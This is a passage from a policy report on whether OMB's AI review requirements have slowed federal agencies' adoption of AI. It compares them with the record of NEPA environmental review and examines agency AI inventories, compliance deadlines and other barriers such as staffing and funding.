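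Doing reviews in parallel does not save staff time. Suppose five specialists have 1,100 working days a year between them, and a full review of a high-impact system takes 110 of those days. Ten reviews would take up all of the team's time for the year, even if none of them delayed a project. Hiring more staff would help, as would reusing documents from one review in another.

Cautious officials do more than a rule requires because they fear blame, so deleting requirements may not help much. Plainly stating that a particular use is not high-impact would probably help more, as would promising that nobody will be penalized for using an exemption properly.

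Deterrence is the hardest harm of review to measure, because an official who expects too much trouble never proposes the project and leaves no record of it. Project records will therefore understate the harm, but critics can also easily exaggerate it for the same reason. Stanford RegLab warned that a broad reading of the draft would "deter and ossify innovation" but could not point to projects that the draft had deterred, because it was not yet in force. Some deterrence is also useful, since an agency probably loses very little when a manager drops an idea because the form asks for its expected benefits.

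### What a year's wait costs

In 2024 Pahlka wrote that an AI system would be outdated after four months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they slightly more than double in four months, so Pahlka's remark fairly described the best models.

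If the length of tasks that the best AI models can do doubles every 3.6 months, that length grows about tenfold during a 12-month approval process. If the best model could do a one-hour task when the agency applied, the best model at approval could do a ten-hour task.

An agency that takes a year to approve an AI service need not stay a year behind, because vendors can update an approved product. Suppose the agency then needs only a month to check each new version. After the first year, its staff are one month behind, and the best model elsewhere can handle tasks about 21 per cent longer than theirs can. If every new version needs another twelve months, the best model elsewhere can handle tasks ten times as long as theirs can, for as long as models keep improving at the same rate. The time taken to approve updates therefore matters more in the long run than the time taken to approve the product.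 Some retesting is still worth a month's delay, since a new version may have faults that the old one did not.

A longer time horizon may also be of little use to the agency. A model that could summarise a disability file accurately a year ago would still be good enough today, so the agency would lose only the year of use. If the disability agency hears 1,000 appeals a month and the tool would let it hear 1,100, a year's wait means 1,200 fewer people get a decision in that time.

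## What does the record of environmental review show?

Environmental review is the best-documented case of a procedure that critics blame for slowing government. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. It covers projects that agencies build themselves and private projects that need a federal permit, land or money. Researchers have counted how many pages the reviews run, how many years they take and how many lawsuits they lead to, so the record can help show how much a duty to write an assessment can slow an agency.

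### Three levels of review

Most actions need only a categorical exclusion, in which the agency confirms that the action belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect. For other actions, if the agency doesn't expect a significant effect or doesn't know whether there will be one, it writes an environmental assessment. The assessment leads to either a finding of no significant impact or a full study, called an environmental impact statement. The agency announces the study and publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. It then takes public comments, responds to them in a final version and records its decision.

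| | When an agency uses it | Legal limits since 2023 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This type of action normally has no significant effect | None | One or two days at the Energy Department; 177 days on average at the Forest Service |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know | One year; 75 pages | 9.6 months on average at the Transportation Department, for those begun and finished in 2021–2023 |
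| Environmental impact statement | The agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect | Two years; 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinary complexity | A median of 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 |

The time a review takes depends heavily on the agency. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race 2020) reports that exclusions, the lightest level of review under NEPA, took some officials a day and those at the Forest Service almost six months. The Forest Service's projects may be harder to review, but the law alone can't explain a gap that large.

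Impact statements are rare. Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 energy-related reviews in *NEPA by the Numbers*, a report for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, and found that 91 per cent were exclusions. Roughly one in eleven went further, close to the one in eight federal AI uses that agencies class as high-impact. But impact statements cover the biggest projects and cost far more than other reviews. Between 2003 and 2012 the Energy Department reported an average cost of $5.8 million for an impact statement and $110,000 for an environmental assessment.

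### How a short law grew

Congress passed NEPA with little debate and never discussed whether courts would review the impact statements the law required. The requirement was a late addition, and agencies at first took it lightly. In the summer of 1971, state highway departments drafted 423 impact statements, most of them under 15 pages long.

That July, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had written rules that let its hearing boards ignore environmental issues unless someone raised them. The judges threw out the rules, saying that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". Judges would check closely whether an agency had followed the procedure but leave the final choice to the agency. Also that year, a judge in another case stopped work on a half-built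 dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not properly studied the alternatives. By March 1973, opponents had filed 363 NEPA lawsuits and courts had issued 51 injunctions.

The Supreme Court confirmed this division in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a ski resort in a national forest. A lower court had ruled that the Forest Service's review must include a complete plan for reducing the harm. The Court disagreed, because NEPA "does not mandate particular results, but simply prescribes the necessary process". An agency may therefore approve a damaging project if it has described the damage properly.

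An opponent who can't win by showing that a project is bad has to find something the agency failed to study. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, describe a "cat and mouse" pattern in which opponents look for missing topics and agencies respond by studying everything, which officials call "litigation proofing". In a 2010 survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of a lawsuit above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an impact statement.

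In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, told agencies that impact statements should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex projects. The Council's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) measured 656 final statements and found a median of 447 pages and a mean of 661, plus appendices averaging 1,042 pages. Only 7 per cent were within 150 pages. These counts slightly overstate the length because they include summaries, lists of contributors and some of the public's comments. About half of the 2018 statements had a main text within 300 pages. The Council named possible lawsuits, complexity and the needs of several agencies as reasons for the length, but did not measure how much each contributed.

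### How long reviews take and how often people sue

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements. The median time from announcement to final version fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41 per cent within two years. A few took much longer, including 15 that took 13 to 14 years. The Council did not subtract pauses, such as waits for funding or for a developer to change its plans, so these figures overstate the time agencies spent on analysis. They also leave out any work done before the announcement.

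Researchers reach opposite conclusions about lawsuits mainly because they use different denominators. Ruple and Race counted 1,499 NEPA suits between 2001 and 2013, about 115 a year, and compared them with an estimated 51,000 decisions a year. They think the resulting rate, one suit for every 450 decisions, shows that the burden "may be overstated". But about 95 per cent of those decisions were exclusions, which few people have a reason to challenge. Ruple and Race also found that courts ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 per cent of final impact statements. Between 2005 and 2013, courts found 6.9 per cent inadequate. Both figures leave out suits that the parties settled or dropped.

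Bennon and Wilson studied only large projects, 171 in energy and 184 in transport, that received a final impact statement between 2010 and mid-2018. They searched legal databases for each project by name and found lawsuits against 100 of them (28 per cent), 89 of which faced a NEPA claim. Opponents sued over 64 per cent of solar projects, 50 per cent of pipelines, 38 per cent of wind projects and 31 per cent of transmission lines. By autumn 2022 developers had completed 47 per cent of all the projects and cancelled 14 per cent. The study can't show how many cancellations NEPA caused, and it leaves out projects that developers gave up before the final statement. The solar projects it covers are also an unusual minority, since about 95 per cent of US solar capacity is on private land.

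*Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024), by the Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, examined 387 appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022. It found that agencies won about 80 per cent of them, and that an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of the review and the end of the appeal. The institute concluded that the lawsuits mostly cause delay. Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, objected that the sample missed every case that ended in a district court before reaching an appeals court. The institute later extended the work to more than 1,400 cases from both levels in *The Procedural Hangover*. The median project in that study spent one year and seven months in court, and 26 per cent of rulings found a legal flaw that the agency had to fix.

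These times are closer to an upper limit on the delay than a measure of it, because a project can often go ahead during a lawsuit unless a judge stops it. Between 2001 and 2013, courts issued about 32 injunctions a year, compared with 115 new suits. But a lawsuit can stop a private project without an injunction, because a bank may refuse to lend until the case is over.

The trend in litigation is also uncertain. Ruple and Race found that new suits fell by 30 per cent between 2001 and 2013, while the Breakthrough Institute reports that appeals from 2013 to 2022 were 56 per cent above an earlier rate. NAEP, an association of environmental professionals, counted 234 appeals court opinions for the same ten years, compared with the Breakthrough Institute's 387, and its yearly average was almost the same as in the previous seven years. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from how researchers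 count cases.

The Breakthrough Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to reduce wildfire risk on about 7,000 acres of California forest. The Forest Service finished its review in 2012, and an environmental group sued in 2013 over the northern spotted owl. In 2017 a judge found that the Forest Service had not adequately analyzed the owl's habitat and halted the project with an injunction. The Forest Service supplied the missing analysis, the judge lifted the injunction in 2018, and an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site. The institute admits that nobody can tell how much the delay mattered. The injunction lasted only about thirteen months, so other causes, perhaps including caution during the appeal, probably explain much of the delay.

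### Why few lawsuits can still mean long documents

In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100 large projects and would lose in court over seven of them, but it can't know in advance which seven. Each defeat would cost $100 million in delay and repeated work. Extra study costing $2 million a project would reduce the defeats to three. The agency would spend $200 million to avoid $400 million in losses, so it would make sense to study every project further, including the 93 that no court would have faulted. A researcher could then fairly call defeats rare, at three in a hundred, even though fear of lawsuits had added to all 100 documents.

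The agency can also easily spend too much on extra study. An official whose career would suffer from a defeat might count its cost double and approve up to $8 million of extra study per project. At that limit, the agency would spend $800 million to avoid the same $400 million in losses.

The one-in-450 lawsuit rate can't settle the argument, because a low rate may show either that review is a light burden or that agencies have put heavy effort into avoiding lawsuits. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports permitting reform, accepts Ruple and Race's data but thinks it mostly supports reform.

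There is some evidence that slower agencies face fewer suits. The Federal Highway Administration took a median of 6.9 years from announcement to decision, and opponents sued it about a third as often as its share of impact statements would predict. The Forest Service took 2.9 years, and opponents sued it 1.4 times as often as predicted. Ruple and Race therefore warn that strict deadlines could lead to more lawsuits, which would cancel out the time saved. But their comparison covers only eight agencies and is not statistically significant, and logging attracts organised opponents however long the study takes. They also cite an estimate that the median NEPA lawsuit lasts 23 months, which suggests that spending four extra years on review to avoid one is not worthwhile unless the extra study also improves the project.

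### Did review improve decisions?

NEPA's supporters say it improves projects, but there is much less data on this than on delay. Bennon and Wilson think the law has probably helped the environment, because an official who has to study harm and compare alternatives will sometimes choose the less harmful one. They add that nobody can prove this benefit or the law's wider costs by comparing the country with a version of itself that never had NEPA.

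An agency can avoid a full impact statement by changing a project until its effects are no longer significant, which gives officials a reason to reduce harm early. James Watkins, energy secretary under the first President Bush, told Congress in 1992 that he was grateful for NEPA because, without it, political pressure might have forced him to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. That is one official's opinion, but his department bore the burden of review.

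Bennon and Wilson describe research by Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow, who found that spending per mile of US freeway more than tripled in real terms between the 1950s and the early 1990s. Highways built after 1970 had more bends and more structures, such as bridges, which suggests that residents were getting routes changed. Some of those changes surely protected homes and parks. Brooks and Liscow could not separate NEPA's effect from that of other ways citizens gained influence, so the finding is weak evidence of the law's benefits and of its costs.

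If 26 per cent of rulings find a real flaw, then some reviews are poor and lawsuits do some good by exposing them. But these rulings show only that a study was incomplete. In the Smokey case the Forest Service supplied more analysis, and nothing in the Breakthrough Institute's account suggests that the plan for the forest changed.

### What has changed since 2023

Congress turned the old advice on length into law in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 and added deadlines, which agencies can extend. Zapatka and Landau found that 83 per cent of energy-related environmental assessments since then have met the 75-page limit, but 35 per cent of impact statements still exceed 300 pages. They call the reduction in length "real, but modest". They did not count appendices, which the limits don't cover, so agencies may have moved some text there.

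It is less clear that the deadlines saved time. The median time to complete an impact statement had already fallen to 2.5 years by 2021, two years before Congress set the deadlines. In January 2025 the Council said it was too early to measure their effect. In July 2025 Congress let developers pay 125 per cent of a review's expected cost in return for a shorter deadline.

The Council then lost its role as rule-maker. In early 2025 a federal court struck down its latest regulations because the Council "isn't a regulatory agency", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Environmental Adviser Sees Permitting Plans Taking Shape* (2026). President Trump had already told the Council to propose withdrawing its NEPA rules, and it did so that April. Agencies began publishing their own procedures on 30 June, according to the White House's *CEQ Releases Guidance to Streamline NEPA Reviews* (2025). A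 developer who needs approval from three agencies may now face three sets of procedures, though all three must follow the statute.

The Supreme Court made the largest change on 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of north-eastern Utah. The federal rail regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted it for not fully studying the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, though three justices agreed only with the result. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that NEPA did not require the regulator to study separate projects. He told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study and in how much detail, and said that a flaw in a study doesn't always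 justify blocking the project.

Babst (2025), an environmental lawyer, noted that Kavanaugh called for a "course correction" in the lower courts, and so far they seem to be making one. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of later decisions and found a strong trend towards deference to agencies. Agencies still lose if they break a specific requirement or don't explain their decisions.

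The administration reports faster reviews too. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) counts 195 new categorical exclusions and says the Interior Department can use emergency procedures to approve some energy and mining projects in under 28 days. The department completed one environmental assessment in 14 days, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*. These examples show what the new procedures allow, but not how long a typical review now takes. Xuereb (2026), in *The Price of Speed*, objects that the changes redistribute risk. For example, people who live near a project will find it harder to stop it if the agency missed its harms.

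*Seven County* can also be used to test the theory that fear of lawsuits makes documents long. If the theory is right, impact statements begun after May 2025 should be clearly shorter and take less time to finish. At the 2024 pace, a typical statement begun then would not be ready until the second half of 2027.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

An AI impact assessment resembles an environmental study in that the agency describes its own project, predicts the harm, compares the project with not doing it, and remains free to go ahead afterwards. Critics of AI review therefore often expect it to grow as environmental review did. Whether they are right depends on why environmental review grew.

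The most important difference between NEPA and OMB's memorandum is the right to sue. NEPA documents grew because an opponent could sue to stop a project over a missing topic. Nobody can do that to an AI project under the memorandum, which gives the public no enforceable rights, so a short assessment is much safer for the agency. Officials may still write too much because they fear auditors or Congress, but the NEPA studies measure the effects of lawsuits and provide little evidence of how strong those other fears are.

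Solar projects spent an average of 2.4 years in review, while new highways spent 9.6. Bennon and Wilson attribute part of the gap to who loses money from delay. Private investors do, so they push to finish the study and accept the risk of a lawsuit, whereas a public agency can keep revising. An agency that wants an AI tool is more like a highway department. The delay hurts claimants waiting for decisions, who may not know the tool exists and can't press anyone to finish the review. AI reviews could therefore drag on even without lawsuits. However, AI projects have few opponents who gain from delay the way a pipeline's neighbours do.

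A mistake with AI is usually easier to undo than environmental damage. Nobody can put back an old forest after a highway goes through it, so the case for a complete study first is strong. An agency can switch off a model in an afternoon, so it can reasonably do a shorter written review beforehand and learn more from a small trial. But switching off the model doesn't undo its decisions. A person who loses their home after being wrongly refused a benefit may not get it back even if the benefit is restored. The case for a shorter review is therefore weaker when AI is used in decisions about benefits or arrests.

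NEPA is a particularly poor model for regulating a product that keeps changing. An impact statement describes one project, and the agency writes a supplement if important new information appears. The median statement took 26 months in 2024, and a vendor that released a new version every four months would release six in that time. Supplements also did worse in court. Ruple and Race found that courts ruled on the adequacy of 28.9 per cent of them and, from 2005 to 2013, found 15 per cent inadequate, about twice the rate for original statements. An AI law that let people sue over every update would copy one of NEPA's worst features.

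NEPA's better way to avoid repetition is tiering, where an agency studies a whole programme once and then writes a shorter study for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered impact statements for low-carbon energy were faster than ordinary ones, though their figures exclude the time spent on the first study. Agencies rarely use the method. Programme-wide and tiered studies together made up only 12 per cent of the assessments and statements on low-carbon energy projects.

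Environmental review is also more public than AI review. Anyone can read a draft impact statement, point out an error and expect a response in the final version. OMB doesn't require agencies to publish their AI impact assessments, so officials have less reason to write defensively, but outsiders can't correct errors in the assessments. In the Smokey case, the Forest Service looked harder at the owl's habitat only because an outside group had read the review and gone to court. An agency could publish its AI assessments without giving anyone a right to sue over them, which would keep some of the benefit of outside scrutiny.

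NEPA's history is therefore good evidence about what might happen if courts enforced AI assessments, but fairly weak evidence about the assessments agencies write now.

### Could courts come to enforce AI assessments?

NEPA contains no right to sue, so people who oppose an agency's decision use the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It lets people harmed by a final agency action ask a court to set it aside if it is unlawful or "arbitrary" and "capricious". The 1946 act applies to most federal agencies, so AI assessments could be challenged in court the same way.

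A claimant could already challenge a decision that an agency made with AI by arguing that relying on an untested model was arbitrary. Challenging the model itself would be harder, because a judge might decide that starting to use a model determines nobody's rights and that the only final action is the denial of a particular claim. The claimant would have a stronger case if the agency had written OMB's practices into its own binding regulations. Since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a deportation case, courts have often held agencies to such regulations even when no statute required them.

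Caputo would go further and have courts review agencies' use of AI. An agency that used AI in a decision would keep a dossier on the model's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule the model applies would require new procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their tools. Caputo expects this to reduce the total burden, because one audit can support thousands of decisions. That seems plausible for a stable model. But under NEPA, judges also began by promising to leave the substance to agencies and check only the procedure. Lawyers might search an AI dossier for missing tests as they search impact statements for missing topics.

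A new statute would be the surest route to court enforcement, which Congress could create without meaning to. If Congress wrote a duty to assess AI into law and did not mention lawsuits, courts would probably allow them, since they generally presume that people may challenge unlawful agency action. Judges might then follow *Seven County* and defer to an agency on which tests to run, but they would be less likely to defer on what the law means. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges would decide for themselves when an output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Agencies unsure how judges would rule might assess every tool that came close to meeting that standard. To prevent lawsuits over the assessments, Congress would have to rule them out explicitly, which it did not do with NEPA.

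## Have review requirements slowed government use of AI?

Federal agencies list far more uses of AI than they did before OMB wrote its safeguards, so review has not stopped them from adopting it. OMB counted 1,757 uses in December 2024 and 3,611 in the 2025 inventory. Of the uses in the 2025 inventory, 445 are high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Critics argue that agencies would have moved faster with less review, and the growth alone doesn't rule that out.

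### What the inventories count

Part of the reported doubling in federal AI use cases between 2024 and 2025 reflects late reporting. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* put the increase at 105 per cent. That figure is based on an early total of 1,757 from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), which did not yet include four agencies. Within weeks, the Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration had added 376 uses, bringing the total in OMB's January 2025 update to 2,133. Growth from that base is 69 per cent. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425. Its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency had begun to report research projects it used to leave out. Excluding NASA, growth from the updated base is 51 per cent.

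Many of the listed AI uses are not yet in service. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60 per cent of uses with a known stage were pilots or still in preparation. Agencies had retired about 9 per cent of all listed uses.

The inventories also don't show how much officials use a listed tool. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, so a chatbot open to thousands of staff might not get its own entry. Meanwhile, some agencies listed the statistical languages R and Stata as separate uses, occasionally more than once. According to FedScoop, OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000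 employees in 2025. This is probably the biggest change in how officials use AI, but it hardly affects the number of uses listed.

Agencies can also be years late in listing their AI uses. In November 2022 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not add the tool even to its internal list until June 2025, according to GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026). GAO also found several tools for building criminal cases that were not on any list. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 uses on its internal list and published 49. The rest were mostly sensitive or research projects, which agencies may withhold.

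The missing dates are the worst gap for measuring delay. OMB's form records when a use became operational or when its pilot began, but not when somebody proposed the project or when each review started and finished. Agencies list a cancelled project only if it was in the previous year's inventory, so an idea that a manager dropped after seeing the forms never appears.

Riskier uses of AI grew more slowly than other uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, but relabelling could plausibly explain the whole gap. The riskier category grew by 27 per cent, from 351 uses to 445, while all other uses grew by 78 per cent, or 55 per cent without NASA. That difference would be consistent with the heavier duties slowing the uses they cover. However, OMB narrowed the category between the two inventories, and agencies put 110 uses into a new group, "presumed high-impact but determined not". If those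 110 are counted as riskier uses, the riskier category grew by 58 per cent and the rest, again without NASA, by 49 per cent. This correction is rough, because agencies could also rebut a presumption in 2024.

The timing also doesn't support the critics' claim that review requirements slow AI use. Reported uses tripled from 710 to 2,133 between the 2023 and 2024 inventories, as OMB was introducing M-24-10, and grew much more slowly in the year OMB relaxed the rules. Better models and changed reporting instructions affected both years, so these figures can't show that review is harmless, but they make it hard to attribute the 2025 growth to the relaxed rules.

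### What happened on 3 April 2026

Agencies had to document the minimum practices for every high-impact use of AI by the deadline or end that use. FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done for the article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
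| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to preparation |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Reported compliance, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
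| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply and had posted no updated inventory |

Some relabelling was surely right, since an office assistant that drafts emails at a national laboratory poses no obvious threat to civil rights. Other cases are harder to defend. Brookings found that one Justice Department office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another listed what seems to be the same tool as not high-impact. Officials have used PATTERN to help decide who is eligible for early release.

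Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses by name across the two inventories. Of those that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 stayed in the riskier category and 32 left it, including nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Only eight uses moved into the riskier category. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

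Homeland Security used that reasoning most. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was a Palantir tool that extracts information from warrants and criminal records to help immigration officers find people. The department argued that the tool only produced addresses. But officers need to know where to go to make an arrest, even if the address may not be the legal basis for it.

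Even where the department accepted the label, it often launched systems before completing the required safeguards. Its agents had been using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks a person's face and fingerprints against government records, since May 2025. Eight months later, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) still had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process. The department updated its inventory in July 2026, three months late, and a partial shutdown of more than 50 days contributed to the delay. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department filled in most of the missing safeguards, but it also moved a licence plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard fields. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguard requirements.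 In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) still judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department fell short of minimal standards.

An agency that reports no high-impact uses of AI may not have looked for them. The Small Business Administration reported none in April, but in September its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had also left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its inventory. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag somebody's loan as fraudulent. Also in September, Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of the AI it was using.

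By Brookings' count, more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in service across the government in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies may have done the work without recording it, but Brookings also counted fields that agencies had marked "in process" on systems already in use.

M-24-10's deadline of December 2024 had been no firmer. Agencies got extensions of up to a year for 206 of the 227 riskier uses then on the list, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* (2024). Four months after that deadline, Vought replaced the memorandum and started a new compliance period. Most high-impact tools already running in 2024 therefore faced no firm deadline until April 2026.

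Agencies were slow to carry out AI mandates before OMB wrote any safeguards. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked 45 requirements in two executive orders and the AI in Government Act. From public information, they could verify that the government had carried out fewer than 40 per cent. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had published no AI inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Most of the requirements were to plan and report, so ignoring them didn't put an untested system into use, but the findings are early evidence that issuing a requirement often changes little. Ho directs Stanford RegLab, which warned OMB in the same year that its draft safeguards would deter useful projects.

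### Can a rule that agencies ignore slow them down?

An impact assessment does not delay a tool if the agency starts using the tool before finishing the assessment. Agencies had left so many of the AI-specific duties unfinished for the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory that these duties were probably not the main cause of delay for those uses.

The low use of waivers suggests the same thing, though less clearly. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that 17 of the 20 agency compliance plans available in autumn 2025 described a waiver process, but no agency confirmed having granted a waiver. Around the April deadline, almost the only waiver that FedScoop could find excused a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the Energy Department had classed that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't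 need a waiver. The required practices may rarely hinder agencies, or chief AI officers may fear signing a waiver, as RegLab predicted, and find it easier to relabel the use, call it a pilot or miss the deadline.

Deployed systems are a poor basis for judging delay, however, because they include only projects that passed review or bypassed it. A conscientious agency that is still testing its model has nothing in service yet, so the comparison leaves it out. Veterans Affairs had 215 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, of which 90 were deployed. Some of the others may have been waiting for review, but they may just as well have been waiting for money or data, and some were pilots or retired.

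The best evidence that the rule has slowed agencies comes from hiring. In the August 2026 memo on hiring, Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), told department heads that failing to adopt AI might be harming the "efficiency and quality" of federal hiring. FedScoop reported that OPM described AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, checking files before an offer and studying hiring statistics as mostly not high-impact. OPM also reminded agencies that a high-impact label doesn't forbid a use. It probably wouldn't have written this if agencies had been ignoring the category. But OPM gave no count of delayed projects, and it had a reason to blame caution because it wants agencies to use more AI.

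Review requirements can be weakly enforced and still make some agencies too cautious. ICE began using a model to score résumés in January 2026, before it had finished testing it, while other agencies apparently avoided AI in hiring because they thought the safeguards would apply. An unenforced rule burdens only the offices that take it seriously, which are probably the ones that would have been careful anyway.

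Agencies can't skip security authorisation or contracting reviews as easily as the impact assessment, because officials enforce them much more strictly. In both 2024 and 2025, the Energy Department complained that its staff could not get the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for FedRAMP authorisation. Critics therefore have a better case against the older security and purchasing reviews than against OMB's AI safeguards.

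### What else holds agencies back

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) asked officials at 12 agencies about their difficulties with generative AI, which produces text or images.

| Obstacle | Agencies that reported it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy, for example on privacy, security and purchasing | 10 |
| Access to computing and other technical resources | 8 |
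| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training skilled staff | 6 |
| Keeping the agency's own rules on acceptable use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false outputs | 5 |
| Data security rules that may prevent some research | 5 |
| Delays in FedRAMP authorisation | 3 |

Critics can fairly cite the top row, but the table counts agencies and does not measure delay. An obstacle that irritates ten agencies may cause less delay than one that stops three completely. Most of the policies GAO describes under that heading also predate OMB's AI memoranda, so repealing M-25-21 would leave them in place.

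Agencies ranked the barriers differently in their own compliance plans, where data and computing infrastructure were among the most common complaints. The Transportation Department wrote that it had enough ideas but lacked computing tools and data fit for AI, and that its security and compliance processes caused friction. Two small agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency for the District of Columbia, reported no specific barriers, although they were under the same memorandum.

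Brookings examined inventories and job advertisements, interviewed 11 current and former officials, and found shortages of people and money and a fear of being blamed for failure. Of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, just under 3 per cent mentioned AI in the advertisement. Budgeting begins a year and a half before the financial year, so an agency has to guess what AI will cost and be able to do long before it can spend anything. As for the fear of blame, several technologists who had managed to expand a pilot told Brookings that a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment had mattered a lot.

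Agency size seems to matter a great deal. In 2025, large agencies averaged 211 AI uses each, midsize agencies 48, and small agencies five. They all follow the same OMB memorandum, so the text of the rules can't explain the gap by itself, and large agencies have more work that AI could do. But a fixed amount of paperwork is a greater burden on a small agency. An assessment that takes one specialist two months is an inconvenience at Veterans Affairs and may be impossible at an agency without such a specialist.

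Agencies also need people who can tell whether an AI product works. In a GAO study of AI purchasing at four agencies, officials reported difficulty getting access to data scientists who could judge vendors' proposals, according to ExecutiveGov. This difficulty slows purchases whether or not an impact assessment is required, and it may lead agencies to buy products that don't work.

The job cuts of 2025 made these shortages worse. Officials in the IRS's research unit told GAO that they had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time, and the agency had no plan to replace their skills. Between the start of 2025 and March 2026, the government advertised 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 AI-related listings in 2024. Many of the specialists the Biden administration had recruited were still on probation and so were easier to dismiss, though Brookings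 could not determine how many left.

Even so, the number of listed uses kept growing. FedScoop reported that the Treasury went from 54 uses to 129 in a year, and that the IRS contributed to the increase even though its IT workforce had shrunk by 16 per cent since the start of the administration. Managers may be turning to AI because they have fewer staff, or they may be listing tools that nobody has time to build.

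Staff cuts and review requirements also make each other's effects worse. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department IT official called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop after the cuts. Suppose four specialists can review 40 tools a year, exactly as many as their agency proposes, and two of them lose their jobs. The queue now grows by 20 tools a year, although no rule has changed. Either abolishing the review or rehiring the reviewers would stop that growth, so an observer can't divide the delay neatly between the requirement and the cuts.

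On this evidence, OMB's AI safeguards are one of several things slowing government use of AI, and probably not the main one. Nearly every source also lists data, staff and money as obstacles, and agencies have often gone ahead without completing the safeguards. Security and purchasing reviews appear to slow adoption more, but nobody has measured how many months they add to AI projects in particular.

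### Businesses, Canada and Britain

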